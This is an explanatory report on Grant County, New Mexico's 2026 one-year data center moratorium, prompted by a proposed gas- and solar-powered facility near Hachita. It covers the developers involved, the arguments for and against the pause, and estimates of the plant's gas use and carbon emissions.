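# The one-year data center moratorium in Grant County, New Mexico

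## Grant County and the data center proposed near Hachita

On October 22, 2026, the commissioners of Grant County, in southwestern New Mexico, approved a one-year moratorium on data centers after hearing from a developer of one proposed for the county, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Grant County commissioners approve data center moratorium* (2026). The ordinance on their agenda covered data centers and the infrastructure directly supporting them on the county's unincorporated land, which is outside any town or city, according to Silver City Radio's *Local News* (2026).

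A proposal to build a gas-powered data center on a cattle ranch near the small community of Hachita prompted the vote. The proposal had become public eight weeks before the vote, and for most of that time nearly everything residents knew about it came from one legal notice in the local newspaper.

### The county and its panhandle

Silver City is the county seat and the home of Western New Mexico University. The smaller towns of the Mining District, such as Hurley, Bayard and Santa Clara, are nearby. Freeport-McMoRan mines copper there, and copper mining has long been a mainstay of the local economy. Water supply was already an old worry in Grant County before the data center was proposed. In August 2026 Silver City Radio reported that Hurley was applying for a grant to complete a well, using water rights that Freeport-McMoRan had donated. The grant would also help finish the design of a regional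 system, decades in the making, that should give communities from Hurley to Tyrone a second source of water.

Hachita lies far south of these towns. Nick Seibel, editor and publisher of the *Silver City Daily Press*, described the county as roughly a rectangle with a tail in KRWG's *A new data center proposed in Grant County and more*, a September radio interview. The tail runs south between Deming and Lordsburg, with Luna County on one side and Hidalgo County on the other. Seibel traced it to a wish, in the county's early days, to have part of the transcontinental railroad inside the county line.

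A large facility in such a narrow strip would have neighbors in Hidalgo and Luna counties, who do not elect Grant County's commissioners. Hidalgo County was considering its own moratorium at the time of the interview.

### Why developers look at places like this

A data center is a building or campus of computers that stores and processes data, including for AI. A county ordinance that halts data centers has to define which buildings it covers. Weaver's *Harnett County Imposes Moratorium On Data Centers* quotes a definition that begins with a "secure, specialized, physical facility that houses network computers", which could describe a fairly modest building. Developers are now planning far larger ones. American servers use three times as much energy as in 2014, and AI work now dominates the growth, according to *Data Centers and New Mexico’s Energy Future*, a presentation from the state's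 Energy, Minerals and Natural Resources Department (EMNRD).

On October 14, 2025, Blake Marcus of Granite Renewables, the company that later presented the Hachita project, met the commissioners of Logan County, in northeastern Colorado, about a data center there. He said the company was looking at several sites in Colorado, Wyoming and New Mexico, according to the minutes from Logan County (2025).

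Marcus described data centers as banks of computers with some sort of cooling system. Developers build them one warehouse at a time because building everything at once takes too much capital, and each warehouse needs about 75 megawatts of power. Developers had tried to stay near cities, Marcus said, but land and energy there were extremely expensive and permits had become hard to get. Granite Renewables was therefore trying to get ahead of the market by moving into areas with easier permitting and more energy. The Colorado site also had few landowners around it, and the closest homes were several miles away.

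Permitting may be easier in a rural county partly because the county has not yet written rules for data centers. A moratorium adopted to write those rules removes some of the county's appeal to developers. Marcus told Logan County that without an understandable path to a permit before the deadline for its power application, the company would put its resources into other sites.

The cost of grid power gives developers of very large data centers a reason to build near gas pipelines. Marcus told the commissioners that a new tariff would require $2.7 million for each megawatt requested, on top of an application costing several hundred thousand dollars. It is unclear from the minutes whether the $2.7 million was a fee or a deposit, but at that rate one 75-megawatt warehouse would require about $200 million. A developer can request less grid power by using on-site gas generation, in which the data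 center makes electricity with its own gas-fired units. This takes a great deal of gas, so it favors land close to a major pipeline.

Another attraction of on-site generation in New Mexico is that the state's Energy Transition Act does not cover power supplied "behind the meter", meaning directly to a customer without going through the utility, as EMNRD told legislators. The act holds utilities to decarbonization targets, and power plants connected to the grid have to fit within them.

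GW Ranch, a project in Pecos County, Texas, would also run on a private grid of gas turbines, solar panels and batteries. Texas regulators have approved 7,650 megawatts of gas-fired capacity for it, according to EnergyTech's *Data Center-Focused GW Ranch Project Clears Texas Air Permitting Hurdle*. That is much more than the developers have described for Hachita.

### What a moratorium is

A moratorium is a temporary legal halt on approving or building something, usually while a government writes rules for it. Counties and cities typically use a data center moratorium to update their code or zoning, according to *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments*, an AI Now Institute guide that recommends such pauses. The institute advises at least 180 days so that residents have a real chance to hear about the issue and take part.

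A moratorium can end in permissive rules, strict rules or a ban. Groton, Connecticut, halted data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year, then permanently banned those larger than 12,500 square feet. The ban did not cover data centers between those two sizes, which the moratorium had halted.

Grant County modeled its approach on that of Socorro County, also in New Mexico, whose commissioners adopted a yearlong moratorium in June 2026. Socorro County's moratorium bars data center development on unincorporated land and sets up an advisory committee of experts and residents to recommend regulations, according to KANW's *New Mexico county adopts yearlong data center moratorium* (2026). Socorro County had no zoning rules when it voted.

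### The notice of August 27

On August 27, 2026, the *Silver City Daily Press* printed a notice in which Site Layer 1, LLC announced plans to build a data center in the south of the county and to apply to the New Mexico Environment Department for an air quality permit by October 1. The notice ran in a section that, according to Searchlight New Mexico, residents typically overlook. Large sources of air pollution need this permit before construction, and publishing a notice is one of the minimum requirements for applicants.

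The gas plant triggered the notice. Seibel told KRWG that the company had to seek the permit because it intended to install large gas-powered generating units. If it had planned to buy its power from the grid, the public might not have heard of the project until later.

The company listed the pollutants it expected to emit and gave figures for gas use and annual greenhouse gas emissions that were high enough to concern state officials. It also gave an operating schedule. Oly Perez, a Silver City resident, told Searchlight New Mexico that standard operation would be "24-7, 365, 52 weeks a year". Perez called the document a permit application, but the company had not filed one yet, so Perez presumably meant the notice.

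The largest omission from the company's notice was water. In early September, neither the water source nor the type of cooling system was publicly known, according to Silver City Radio. Allyson Siwik, executive director of the Gila Resources Information Project, a local environmental group, said that no one had applied to the Office of the State Engineer for water rights. Seibel said that the air permit was the only thing anyone really knew about, and that the company had not really filed for the other approvals it would need.

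Site Layer 1 had not asked local government for incentives either, unlike Project Jupiter, the very large data center under construction at Santa Teresa, in the south of the state. This helps to explain why the news came so late, because a developer that wants a tax break has to go before elected officials to get it. Todd Schulke, a co-founder of the Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group, said that as far as opponents knew there had been no discussions with local politicians.

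### The ranch

The facility would stand on the Hurt Cattle Co.'s historic family ranch, which stretches almost 35 miles from the Mexican border toward Hachita, alongside the Alamo Hueco Mountains. Silver City Radio put the site about 11.8 miles west-northwest of Hachita, and a later bulletin placed it near the small community of Playas. Siwik said the area is prone to dust storms and has some of the darkest night skies in the region, which observatories in Hidalgo County depend on.

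The site is close to the Continental Divide Trail, a long-distance hiking route, and the El Paso Natural Gas pipeline system, which belongs to the energy company Kinder Morgan. Searchlight New Mexico described the facility as adjacent to both, while Schulke put the pipeline two miles away and doubted that its proximity was a coincidence. Schulke is very likely right, because Marcus listed access to natural gas first when explaining to Logan County why the company had chosen its Colorado site.

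A planned pipeline may bring more gas to the area. Silver City Radio reported that the pipeline company Energy Transfer has told Hidalgo County's commissioners about a line of roughly 520 miles from West Texas to Arizona, which would cross 96 parcels in that county. Construction is due in 2028 if federal regulators approve. No reports so far link the pipeline to the data center.

The ranch sits on a mix of private, federal and state land, and the September reporting did not specify which kind the buildings would occupy. If the project needs federal or state land, it will need the consent of that government, whatever the county does. The State Land Office manages state trust land, which New Mexico owns to earn money for public institutions. In September, the state land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, turned down a different data center proposed at Spaceport America.

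### The companies behind Site Layer 1

The company named on the notice, Site Layer 1, had registered with New Mexico on February 5 as a "foreign" limited liability company, meaning one formed in another state, in this case Delaware. Such companies often exist to hold a single project, and the numbered name suggests that this one does.

The only contact the company offered the public was an address in midtown Manhattan. Searchlight New Mexico found that the address leads to an empty floor of an office tower. An investment firm called Corner Venture Capital lists the same address on its LinkedIn page. Schulke and Siwik then searched filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found two projects with matching names: Site Layer 2, in Logan County, Colorado, and Site Layer 4, in Platte County, Wyoming. They traced both to one authorizing individual, David Katz, director of legal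 for Corner Venture Capital.

A named officer connects Corner Venture Capital with the Colorado and Wyoming projects. For Site Layer 1, the published evidence is the shared address and naming scheme, which make some connection hard to doubt but do not show whether the firm owns the project, finances it or has a smaller role.

Lawrence Hurt of Hurt Cattle Co., the landowner, told Searchlight New Mexico by phone in September that conversations with developers had started more than a year earlier. He named the developers as Granite Renewables and declined to comment further. Environment Department spokesperson Drew Goretzka gave further evidence of the company's involvement, saying it had first contacted the department in December.

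Granite Renewables also has ties to the sister projects. Blake Marcus, its director of operations, gave a presentation in Wyoming as "project developer" of Site Layer 4 and spoke in support of Site Layer 2 in Colorado. Granite's founder and chief executive is Ian Marcus, Blake's brother. The brothers' mother, Julie Marcus, is employed by SWCA Environmental Consultants, a firm named among the consultants for the Hachita data center.

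SWCA also did the environmental groundwork in Colorado. SWCA's Ben Gager joined Blake Marcus at the Logan County meeting, where Marcus told the commissioners that SWCA had finalized all the reports showing no fatal flaws at the site. A county that will be asked to rely on such reports has good reason to inquire about a family tie between the developer and the consultant. But the September reporting did not establish what Julie Marcus does at SWCA or whether her work includes any of these projects, and the tie alone is not evidence of a problem with the reports.

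By September, nobody had explained how Corner Venture Capital and Granite Renewables were related. Neither company answered calls and emails from the press. An obvious guess is that one puts up money and the other finds and prepares sites. The Colorado minutes slightly support this guess, because Jim Yahn, a commissioner there, mentioned hearing Marcus talk about investors, but the minutes do not identify them.

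The project was under way for months before the public heard of it. Hurt was talking with developers by late summer 2025. In October, Marcus was telling officials in Colorado about sites in New Mexico. Granite Renewables contacted the Environment Department in December, and Site Layer 1 registered in February. The notice appeared more than six months later.

Logan County had a similar experience. *Massive Data Center Slated for Northeastern Colorado* (Best, 2025) reports that Trae Miller, the director of the county's economic development corporation, did not know of the Granite Renewables project until September 2025. By mid-October, the company was reporting that its environmental studies were done. A developer comparing sites in three states has commercial reasons to keep quiet, so early secrecy is not necessarily sinister, but it means the county enters the discussion after the developer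 has already spent a year or so on the project.

Granite Renewables may not be the company Grant County eventually deals with, either. Marcus told Logan County that the company are "Greenfield developers", who prepare a site up to the start of construction and then partner with a much larger buyer. Marcus gave Oracle, Google and Meta as examples, and also named the US government as a potential purchaser. If the same model applies at Hachita, anything Granite tells commissioners about water, power or jobs is a forecast about someone else's facility, unless the county finds a way to bind the buyer to it.

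### What the developer disclosed in October

In October, Granite Renewables began speaking publicly for the Site Layer project, which settled one of the questions left open in September. Silver City Radio announced on October 7 that the project's developer would address the county commission that Thursday, and on October 12 it named Granite Renewables as the developer that had presented the plans. That report does not mention Corner Venture Capital, whose role remained unclear.

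The plan also looked different from the one in the August notice, which had described a gas plant running every hour of the year. Granite Renewables described a large solar-powered facility with 714 megawatts of solar power and battery storage, and natural-gas generators for supplemental power.

The two accounts can both be accurate. An air quality permit covers sources of pollution, so a company applying for one has little reason to mention solar panels. It also has reason to state the most its generators might run, because it would need permission for that much. The notice may therefore have given the maximum gas generation, while the October presentation gave the company's preferred account of the whole project. The company may instead have changed its design, or its emphasis, after six weeks of local opposition.

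The Colorado project is a reason for caution about the solar at Hachita. It also combined gas, solar panels and batteries, but Marcus described one gigawatt of on-site gas generation and a significant supply from the grid, with 630 megawatts of solar as "ancillary power". The panels would be added later, in stages, as the eventual owner needed more energy, and in places the minutes refer only to the potential to add them. At Hachita the company has presented the solar first and called the gas supplemental. Commissioners would need to know whether the solar or the gas would be built first, and what share of the year the generators would run, to tell how far the Hachita plan differs from the Colorado one.

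The solar array would also increase the amount of land the project needs. In Colorado, buildings, parking lots and other infrastructure would cover almost 500 acres, and the company expected an option on 4,000 more for panels. If all 714 megawatts at Hachita are solar, the same acreage per megawatt implies roughly 4,500 acres of panels, or about seven square miles. A compact gas-fired campus might fit on the ranch's private land alone. A solar array of that size is more likely to need some of the ranch's federal or state land, although the company may have enough private acreage in mind. As of October 12, the project was still in the feasibility stage, according to Silver City Radio, and the commissioners were due to consider the moratorium the following week.

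## From the legal notice to the vote

### Kenney's email

Residents and environmental groups began organizing as soon as they saw the notice. In the first days of September they held a "No Data Centers in Grant County" meeting in Silver City, where people wrote letters and made posters. Some of the early anger was about speed and secrecy. Oly Perez told Searchlight New Mexico that things were moving too fast, and asked for "a second just to even evaluate if this is something that we want."

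James Kenney, the Environment Department's cabinet secretary, emailed the company on Friday, September 4, eight days after the notice appeared. Citing the "overwhelming public response", Kenney wrote that meeting the minimum requirements was "insufficient community engagement for a data center project". He urged the developers to say which officials and community leaders they had met before filing the notice, and when, and to share all their community presentations.

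Kenney's wording implies that the company had met the minimum requirements, so he was asking for more than the notice rules required. Drew Goretzka, the department's spokesperson, was firmer, saying that Kenney had instructed the applicants to "significantly bolster" their local engagement going into the next phase of permitting. A company has reason to please the agency that will decide on its permit, but it is less clear that the department could refuse a permit over poor consultation alone.

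The department had been in contact with Granite Renewables since December, so it could presumably have pressed the company to talk to residents sooner. However, it would not know the project's specifics until the company applied for the permit.

### From Stephens's proposal to October 22

By September 9, Commissioner Nancy Stephens was proposing a one-year moratorium based on Socorro County's, and hoped to put it on the commission's September 24 agenda. Nick Seibel told KRWG that month that many residents were urging the commission to act. Grant County moved quickly once the project was public, and Stephens had a recent ordinance to copy. In Socorro County, residents had opposed a proposed data center for months before the commissioners voted, according to KANW.

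The Grant County commissioners voted four weeks later than Stephens had hoped, and they learned more about the project in the meantime. On September 24 they would have had little information beyond the notice. By mid-October, Granite Renewables had presented its plans. Kenney's email or the prospect of a moratorium may have prompted the company to speak publicly.

Granite Renewables had not applied for the air quality permit by September 9, and the project was still in the feasibility stage on October 12, after the October 1 date given in the notice. This might mean the application was delayed, but a company can also apply for a permit before deciding to build.

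Searchlight New Mexico reported that the commissioners, after hearing from a developer, approved a one-year moratorium on October 22, the same length Stephens had proposed in September. The developer therefore did not persuade them to drop or shorten it. The vote is weak evidence of what they think of the project itself, because a commissioner who would welcome a data center near Hachita could still want the county to have rules before one arrives.

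### What the moratorium covers

The ordinance on the commissioners' agenda covered data centers and the infrastructure "directly" supporting them, though the commissioners could have amended it before voting. Including infrastructure is important for a project with its own power supply. If the ordinance halted only the buildings that house computers, a developer could start on the generators and solar panels during the year and add the computers later. But the word "directly" seems to limit what the ordinance covers. Panels that feed a data center on the same ranch would presumably count as direct support, while a solar farm selling power to the grid probably would not, even if a data center later bought some of that power. A developer who wanted to keep working during the pause might therefore try to present the solar array as a separate project.

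If the year runs from the date of the vote, the moratorium will expire on October 22, 2027. To avoid a gap, the county would need to have its rules in force by then. In Socorro County, an advisory committee provided a starting point for writing rules. Grant County also needs a starting point, because a year is not long for a rural county to study water, power and land use and then adopt regulations.

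The county's vote does not decide the air quality permit, so the state could in principle review an application for the Hachita generators while the moratorium is in force.

### Silver City, Hidalgo County and the state

The county's measure does not cover land in the town of Silver City. A separate moratorium for the town was under discussion by October 14, when Seibel covered it in KRWG's *A data center explores a potential future in Grant County and more* (2026). A town moratorium would do little about the Hachita project, which is far outside Silver City. Its main use would be to stop a different developer, shut out of the surrounding county land, from choosing a site in town instead.

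The moratorium that Hidalgo County was considering in September is more directly relevant to Hachita. If Hidalgo County leaves its land open to data centers, a developer blocked in Grant County could look for a site a short distance to the west, perhaps with access to the same gas pipeline.

State lawmakers may act before Grant County's one-year moratorium ends. Gentin and Bates (2026), in *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session*, reported on December 2 that legislators were working out how long a moratorium should last and what rules data centers should follow afterward. The 60-day session begins in January and should end in March, about seven months before the county's moratorium is likely to expire. The county's commissioners have good reason to follow the session closely, since a state law could settle some of the questions they gave themselves a year to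 answer.

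## The cases for and against the pause

### Time to evaluate

The most modest argument for the moratorium is that the county needs time to think. Oly Perez asked for a moment to evaluate the project without claiming to know that it would harm Grant County. Perez also told Searchlight New Mexico that the county fits what developers now look for, somewhere "rural, remote, not a lot of stuff happening". If so, other proposals will probably follow, and rules would be useful even if Granite Renewables dropped the Hachita site.

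Commissioner Nancy Stephens similarly said that a year would let the county study the potential costs and benefits of data centers and develop regulations, Silver City Radio reported. Supporters of other New Mexico moratoriums have also described them as time to prepare. Lisa Cacari Stone, who co-sponsored Santa Fe County's moratorium, called it "prevention, not prohibition forever", according to KANW's *Santa Fe County becomes latest New Mexico community* (2026). In Raton, near the Colorado border, city commissioner Sally Anne Hoger said that leaders did not intend to keep data centers out but needed safeguards before seriously considering proposals, States Newsroom reported.

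Officials who want the investment can hold this view too. In Logan County, Colorado, commissioner Jim Yahn told an October 2025 meeting about Granite Renewables' project there that he wanted economic development and was willing to move quickly. But all of this was new to the commissioners, and Best reported that Yahn feared having "regrets because we did something in haste" ten years later. The county has two people to review plans and buildings, and expected to raise a fee to pay for outside reviewers. A rural county with so few staff has good reason to settle its rules before a very large application arrives.

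One objection to the pause is that a county can study data centers without halting them. At the Sierra County, New Mexico, commission, Hank Hopkins first moved only to study a moratorium on large data centers, but he moved for an immediate 18-month halt after a hearing that drew more than 60 people, according to Sierra County Citizen's *Sierra County commissioners unanimously endorse 18-month moratorium*. The case for halting first is that a developer could otherwise make progress during the study and perhaps gain legal protection from the resulting rules.

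It is unclear how pressing that danger was at Hachita. The project was still in the feasibility stage ten days before the vote, so construction was probably not imminent. But a halt costs a developer much less at that stage than after it has ordered equipment and hired builders, so October 2026 was a fairly good time to pause if the county was going to do so at all.

A more serious objection is that a moratorium may slow the learning it is supposed to allow. Even the Environment Department has to wait for the permit application to learn the project's specifics. If Granite Renewables stops spending money on the site because of the moratorium, nobody will produce those specifics. The county could still use the year to study its groundwater and other counties' rules, but it would learn little about this data center. Commissioners could reduce the problem by asking the company to keep presenting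 its plans during the pause, though it would probably agree only if it still thought the site was worth the effort.

Another question is how long the pause needs to be. Logan County's commissioners originally had 60 days in mind, but they already had solar and wind rules that they thought needed only minor changes. Stephens wanted Grant County to study data centers as well as regulate them, which is a larger job.

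### Secrecy and the legal minimum

In September, Allyson Siwik of the Gila Resources Information Project was mainly concerned about how little anyone could find out beyond the legal notice. Siwik called this "a huge concern to people". Todd Schulke of the Center for Biological Diversity said the project "came out of the blue".

The company had nonetheless met the legal minimum, which James Kenney, the Environment Department's secretary, considered too little for a data center.

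A developer could fairly reply that the state sets the minimum. If a notice in a local newspaper does not inform the public properly, the state can require something better from every applicant, and applicants would then know the requirements in advance. After Kenney's email, the company had to guess how many meetings would satisfy him. Developers also look at many sites they never build on, and announcing each one would alarm people over projects that would never happen.

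This reply is more convincing for the early months than for August. A developer still comparing sites in three states has little to tell the public. By late August, Site Layer 1 had a location and estimates of its gas use and emissions, and it planned to apply for a permit within about five weeks. It could have held a public meeting in Silver City then without revealing much beyond what was in the notice. Kenney's request for a record of earlier meetings and presentations was also modest, since a company that had consulted people could have answered it in an afternoon.

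Residents had a recent reason to be suspicious. In Doña Ana County, to the east, staff began negotiating over Project Jupiter in May 2025 and did not tell the public until the law required it in late August, according to *Project Jupiter's lesson* (2025), a journalist's commentary. Some county commissioners reportedly did not know for weeks. The Albuquerque Journal reported that staff had signed nondisclosure agreements with the developers and that residents complained about the agreements at later meetings. State representative Micaela Lara Cadena told Michigan Public (2026) that the public had known of the $165 billion project for less than a month when the commission voted on it.

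The comparison is useful, but in Doña Ana County local government knew about the project and kept it from residents, whereas in Grant County, as far as opponents knew, the developers had not talked to local politicians at all. Grant County's commissioners were therefore less to blame for the secrecy and had their own reason to resent it. A moratorium is also a more natural response to a developer that has bypassed the county than to one that has been negotiating with it for months.

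Socorro County's experience suggests that more openness might not have changed the result. Jason Bak, chief executive of Green Data, proposed a 10,000-acre data center there in March 2026 and discussed it at a public meeting that month. Bak promised to respond to feedback and said, "We don't enter into a community unless we're wanted", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Socorro County Officials in New Mexico Agree to Vote* (2026). Bowling's *New Mexico county officials approve process to consider data center moratorium* (2026) reported that residents filled a commission meeting in May to support a moratorium. The county adopted one in June.

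A developer could conclude from this that discussing a project early only gives opponents more time to organize. That gives developers a reason to keep their plans secret, and asking them to be open as a courtesy is unlikely to change that. A rule requiring public meetings before an application would do more, because it would apply to every developer equally.

The Socorro County case also suggests that opponents at Hachita objected to more than secrecy. Grant County's commissioners approved the moratorium after Granite Renewables had presented its plans. Two weeks of openness after a year of silence is a poor test of whether openness would have won residents over, and some may have thought it came too late. But many opponents would probably dislike a large gas-burning facility near Hachita however politely the company introduced it. The complaint about secrecy is a good reason to delay a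 decision but a weak reason to reject the project, because the company can fix it by answering questions.

### Dust, dark skies and the trail

Another local concern is dust storms, which Siwik told Searchlight New Mexico could carry pollution from the facility toward other communities in the region. It is uncertain how much the storms would add to the harm, since wind carries and dilutes exhaust from gas-fired generators whether or not there is dust in the air. The state's air quality review would be the natural place to examine this.

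Construction could cause a different and possibly larger dust problem. Clearing desert ground for buildings and solar panels exposes loose soil, and the solar array that Granite Renewables described in October could cover several square miles. Logan County's commissioners also worried about exposed soil at Granite's project there. Yahn wanted the developer to replant former farmland before installing any panels, so that the soil would not blow or wash away. Plants probably grow back more slowly in the dry country around Hachita, so a similar rule in Grant County might need to limit how much ground a developer could clear at once.

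Rules could do much to protect the dark skies that Hidalgo County's observatories depend on. A data center needs some outdoor lighting at night for safety and security, but a county ordinance can require shielded fixtures, dimmer lamps and motion sensors, which can greatly reduce the light that reaches the sky. Dust and lighting are therefore good reasons to adopt rules before allowing a data center, but they do not show that the county should never allow one.

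The Continental Divide Trail is harder to protect with rules of this kind. Hikers come to this remote stretch partly for the emptiness, and no lighting standard would hide a large industrial site next to the path. The main remedy is to build farther from the trail. The ranch is long and appears to have room for that, but the move might also take the buildings away from the gas pipeline that probably drew the developer to the site.

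A supporter of the project could answer that almost any other location would be worse. Blake Marcus of Granite Renewables made a version of this argument in Colorado, and the Hachita site is also remote. The argument is strong for noise and fumes, because fewer people would live with them. But remoteness increases the harm to the night sky and the trail, which people value because so little is there.

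### Why some opponents want more than a year

Organizers named the September gathering in Silver City "No Data Centers in Grant County". The people who made posters there may not all have wanted a permanent ban, but the name implies much more than a temporary pause.

A one-year moratorium gives people who want no data centers at all only a temporary reprieve. A company that worked on a project for about a year before telling the public can probably wait another year, finish its studies in the meantime, and come back when fewer residents are paying attention. Opponents would then have to organize volunteers again, while the company pays people to do this work.

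Others want a longer pause but not a ban. Santa Fe County (2026) extended its proposed moratorium from 12 months to 18 in response to public input, and Sierra County also chose 18. Six more months would help if Grant County struggles to write its rules in time, but would not satisfy people who think no rules could make a gas-powered data center near Hachita acceptable.

The best argument against going straight to a ban is that the county has not yet done the study that might justify one. A ban would also treat very different projects alike. Someone who objects to burning gas around the clock may accept a small data center that buys its power from the grid and uses hardly any water. The commissioners can still adopt a ban at the end of the year if their findings support it.

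A pause may also hinder this project more than critics of the moratorium expect. If Marcus meant his warning to Logan County about moving on to other sites, and if the same reasoning applies in New Mexico, a year's delay could send Granite Renewables elsewhere. But the pipeline and the cheap land would remain, and another developer could find them just as attractive.

### The landowner and the developer

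Lawrence Hurt, the ranch owner, and Granite Renewables have the most to lose from the moratorium, but they said very little in public in September. Searchlight New Mexico's report that month quoted nobody who opposed a pause. The public argument was unbalanced partly because the company said so little.

A property-rights case can be made against the moratorium, though Hurt did not make it in that report. His family has a historic ranch in dry country, and a data center might bring in far more money than cattle. Selling or leasing part of the ranch could let a family keep the rest. Most of the people asking the county to stop him live a long way from the site and would bear none of the cost of leaving the land as it is. The moratorium also applies to every other landowner in the unincorporated county, including those with no connection to Granite Renewables.

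This view is long-standing in rural New Mexico. KANW reported that Socorro County had no zoning because its farmers and ranchers have historically opposed government telling them what to do on their land. Yet its commissioners adopted their moratorium unanimously. Ranchers can object to government control and still worry about a neighbor's project, particularly one that might draw on the same groundwater as their wells.

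The main reply to the property-rights argument at Hachita is also that the emissions and light would spread beyond the ranch, and an owner's freedom to use land is easiest to defend when the effects stay on it. The property-rights argument covers only part of the ranch, because the state and federal governments own the rest. The moratorium lets the Hurts keep ranching, but they lose a year, or the whole deal if the developer leaves. The loss of the deal could be large, and it would be fair for the commissioners to count it among the costs they have promised to study.

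Granite Renewables argues that it would be a good neighbor as well as a remote one. The company describes its facilities as "engineered for resilience, sustainability, and energy independence", Best reported, and in October 2026 it presented the Hachita project to the county as mainly solar. If this is accurate, Grant County may be delaying one of the better data centers on offer. But the county needs time to check the claim, especially since the August notice described a gas plant running all year.

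Public meetings held early in a project are likely to overstate the opposition to some degree, because the people who expect harm can already identify themselves. When supporters and opponents of Project Jupiter packed a Doña Ana County meeting, union members filled most of the seats. Uriel Apodaca, a union field representative, said there was "a lot of misinformation" about the project and that his union was there to make sure its members had jobs on it, according to Salas in *Chaos erupts at county meeting*. The project was already employing people by then, which gave them a reason to attend. At Hachita nobody has been hired, and most of the people who might be do not know it yet.

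### The message to investors

Trae Miller, who directs Logan County's economic development corporation, made the most direct argument against a moratorium on Granite Renewables' project there. He told Best that he hated to see it "because it sends a negative message to the market". Miller thinks very large data centers suit rural areas because they would employ enough people to matter to a small county without overwhelming it. In a city, he said, people do not get excited about so few jobs. Andrew Fritzer, who chairs the corporation's board, called the project a "once-in-a-generation opportunity".

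Miller's worry is reasonable. Developers compare many sites, and a county that has halted data centers once might do so again, perhaps after a company has spent millions of dollars. A moratorium could therefore deter investors even after it expires. It might also deter companies in other industries if they decide that the county changes its rules whenever a large project appears.

But Miller's job was to attract investment, and he was speaking within weeks of the decision, too early to know whether it had put off any developer. The evidence from New Mexico is limited and mixed. Socorro and Santa Fe counties had both adopted moratoriums before Site Layer 1 published its notice in August, so those moratoriums did not make the company give up on the state. But it had already spent about a year on the Hachita site and may have been reluctant to abandon it. Moratoriums in some counties might even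 have made land in the others more attractive.

Investors probably care more about what follows the pause than about the pause itself. If Grant County adopts clear rules by October 2027, it can offer the understandable path to a permit that Marcus wanted in Colorado, and a developer might prefer that to a county with no rules and an angry public. If the commissioners instead extend the moratorium because the rules are not ready, Miller's warning will seem much more credible.

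The effect of a delay also depends on the data center market. Best quoted a *New York Times* account of skeptics who expect the data center boom to collapse and leave the country with empty buildings. If they are right, a year's delay could make Grant County miss its only chance at a data center, or spare it a half-finished one. Fritzer's "once-in-a-generation" argument depends on the opportunity being both brief and good, and it is hard to be sure of both.

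Some officials oppose moratoriums on legal grounds, even if they don't want data centers. In Hill County, Texas, the commissioners approved a moratorium by a single vote in May 2026, after their attorney warned that it exceeded their authority and would probably bring a lawsuit. Scotty Hawkins, who voted no, said he also wanted to stop data centers but did not believe the moratorium was legal, according to Lakelander's *Hill County passes first data center moratorium* (2026). A commissioner in Raton raised a similar worry about liability, because the city had already signed a memorandum of understanding with a data center company. The reports on Hachita do not mention any such agreement with Grant County, so that risk is probably smaller there.

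### Where the two sides part

Much of this disagreement is over four questions. The first is how much water the data center would use and how much pollution it would emit, since the property-rights argument is much weaker if the effects on neighbors are large. The second is how many lasting jobs and how much public revenue the county would get, which determines what it gives up by waiting. The third is what a New Mexico county can legally stop, and whether a developer can get around the halt or challenge it in court. The fourth is whether a pause would lead to better rules, as supporters expect, or would drive investment away or merely postpone the same fight, as critics expect. The experience of other counties offers some evidence on this last question.

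## Water, gas and emissions

According to the August notice, the facility could use about 2.3 million cubic feet of natural gas an hour. That number is enough to estimate how much electricity the gas plant would generate and how much carbon dioxide it would emit. The company left water out of the notice, so any estimate of water use is much less certain.

### How much electricity the gas could make

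Burning a cubic foot of pipeline gas releases roughly 1,037 British thermal units (Btu) of heat. At 2.3 million cubic feet an hour, the plant would take in about 2.4 billion Btu an hour, or 700 megawatts of heat. Every generator turns only part of that heat into electricity, and how much depends on the equipment.

Project Jupiter is a useful guide because its developers have planned for two kinds of gas equipment. They now intend to use fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction. A pipeline would bring Jupiter 400 million cubic feet of gas a day to generate up to 2,450 megawatts, according to Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that wants a moratorium in New Mexico. At the same rate, the gas at Hachita would generate about 340 megawatts.

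Jupiter's developers first planned to use turbines. The New Mexico Environment Department's *Legal Notice and Preliminary Determination for an Air Quality Permit* describes a "simple-cycle" turbine, which does not use its hot exhaust to make more electricity. The turbines would have produced upward of 2,800 megawatts, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Project Jupiter permit applications forecast massive carbon fuel use*. Paterson's *The Santa Teresa Data Center* reports that they could have emitted more than 14 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. That is about 5 million tons for every 1,000 megawatts. The fuel cells could emit 8.8 million tons a year, according to *Oracle's renewable energy plan raises questions over Project Jupiter emissions, local benefits* (Willis, 2026). That is about 3.6 million tons for every 1,000 megawatts. Emissions are roughly proportional to the gas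 used, so the turbines would need about 40 percent more gas than the fuel cells to make the same electricity. With turbines like these, the Hachita plant would make about 240 megawatts.

The likely output is therefore between 240 and 340 megawatts. Granite Renewables promised "modular gas units" on its website, according to Best. These may be piston engines, which are usually more efficient than simple turbines but less efficient than fuel cells. If each warehouse needs 75 megawatts, as Blake Marcus told Logan County, the gas could power three or four of them.

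The whole campus could still be much larger, since a notice for one gas plant might cover only the first stage. Best reported that the company's Colorado project might need up to two gigawatts in all, including power from solar panels and the grid. The sister project in Wyoming would have "multiple hundreds of megawatts" of generation and storage on 5,344 acres, according to Platte County's *Planning & Zoning Application*. The company would build it over several years and match its size to demand.

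Project Jupiter shows that early estimates of a gas plant's size can be too low. Its developers indicated that it would generate 700 to 900 megawatts when Doña Ana County's commissioners approved its bonds, but the later permit applications were for about three times as much. For Hachita, the air quality permit application should establish the gas plant's size, because it would have to describe the generators. Some details may still come later, as Paterson reported that Jupiter's consultants asked the Environment Department to keep the turbine models confidential for 60 days.

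### Carbon dioxide, cars and homes

If the plant used 2.3 million cubic feet of gas every hour, it would use about 20 billion cubic feet a year. Burning a thousand cubic feet of gas releases about 55 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so the plant would emit about 1.1 million metric tons a year.

Project Jupiter's figures give the same result. Its 400 million cubic feet of gas a day comes to 146 billion a year, so its 8.8 million tons of emissions work out to about 120 pounds per thousand cubic feet. At that rate, the Hachita plant would emit 1.2 million short tons (the 2,000-pound tons that American air permits normally use), or 1.1 million metric tons.

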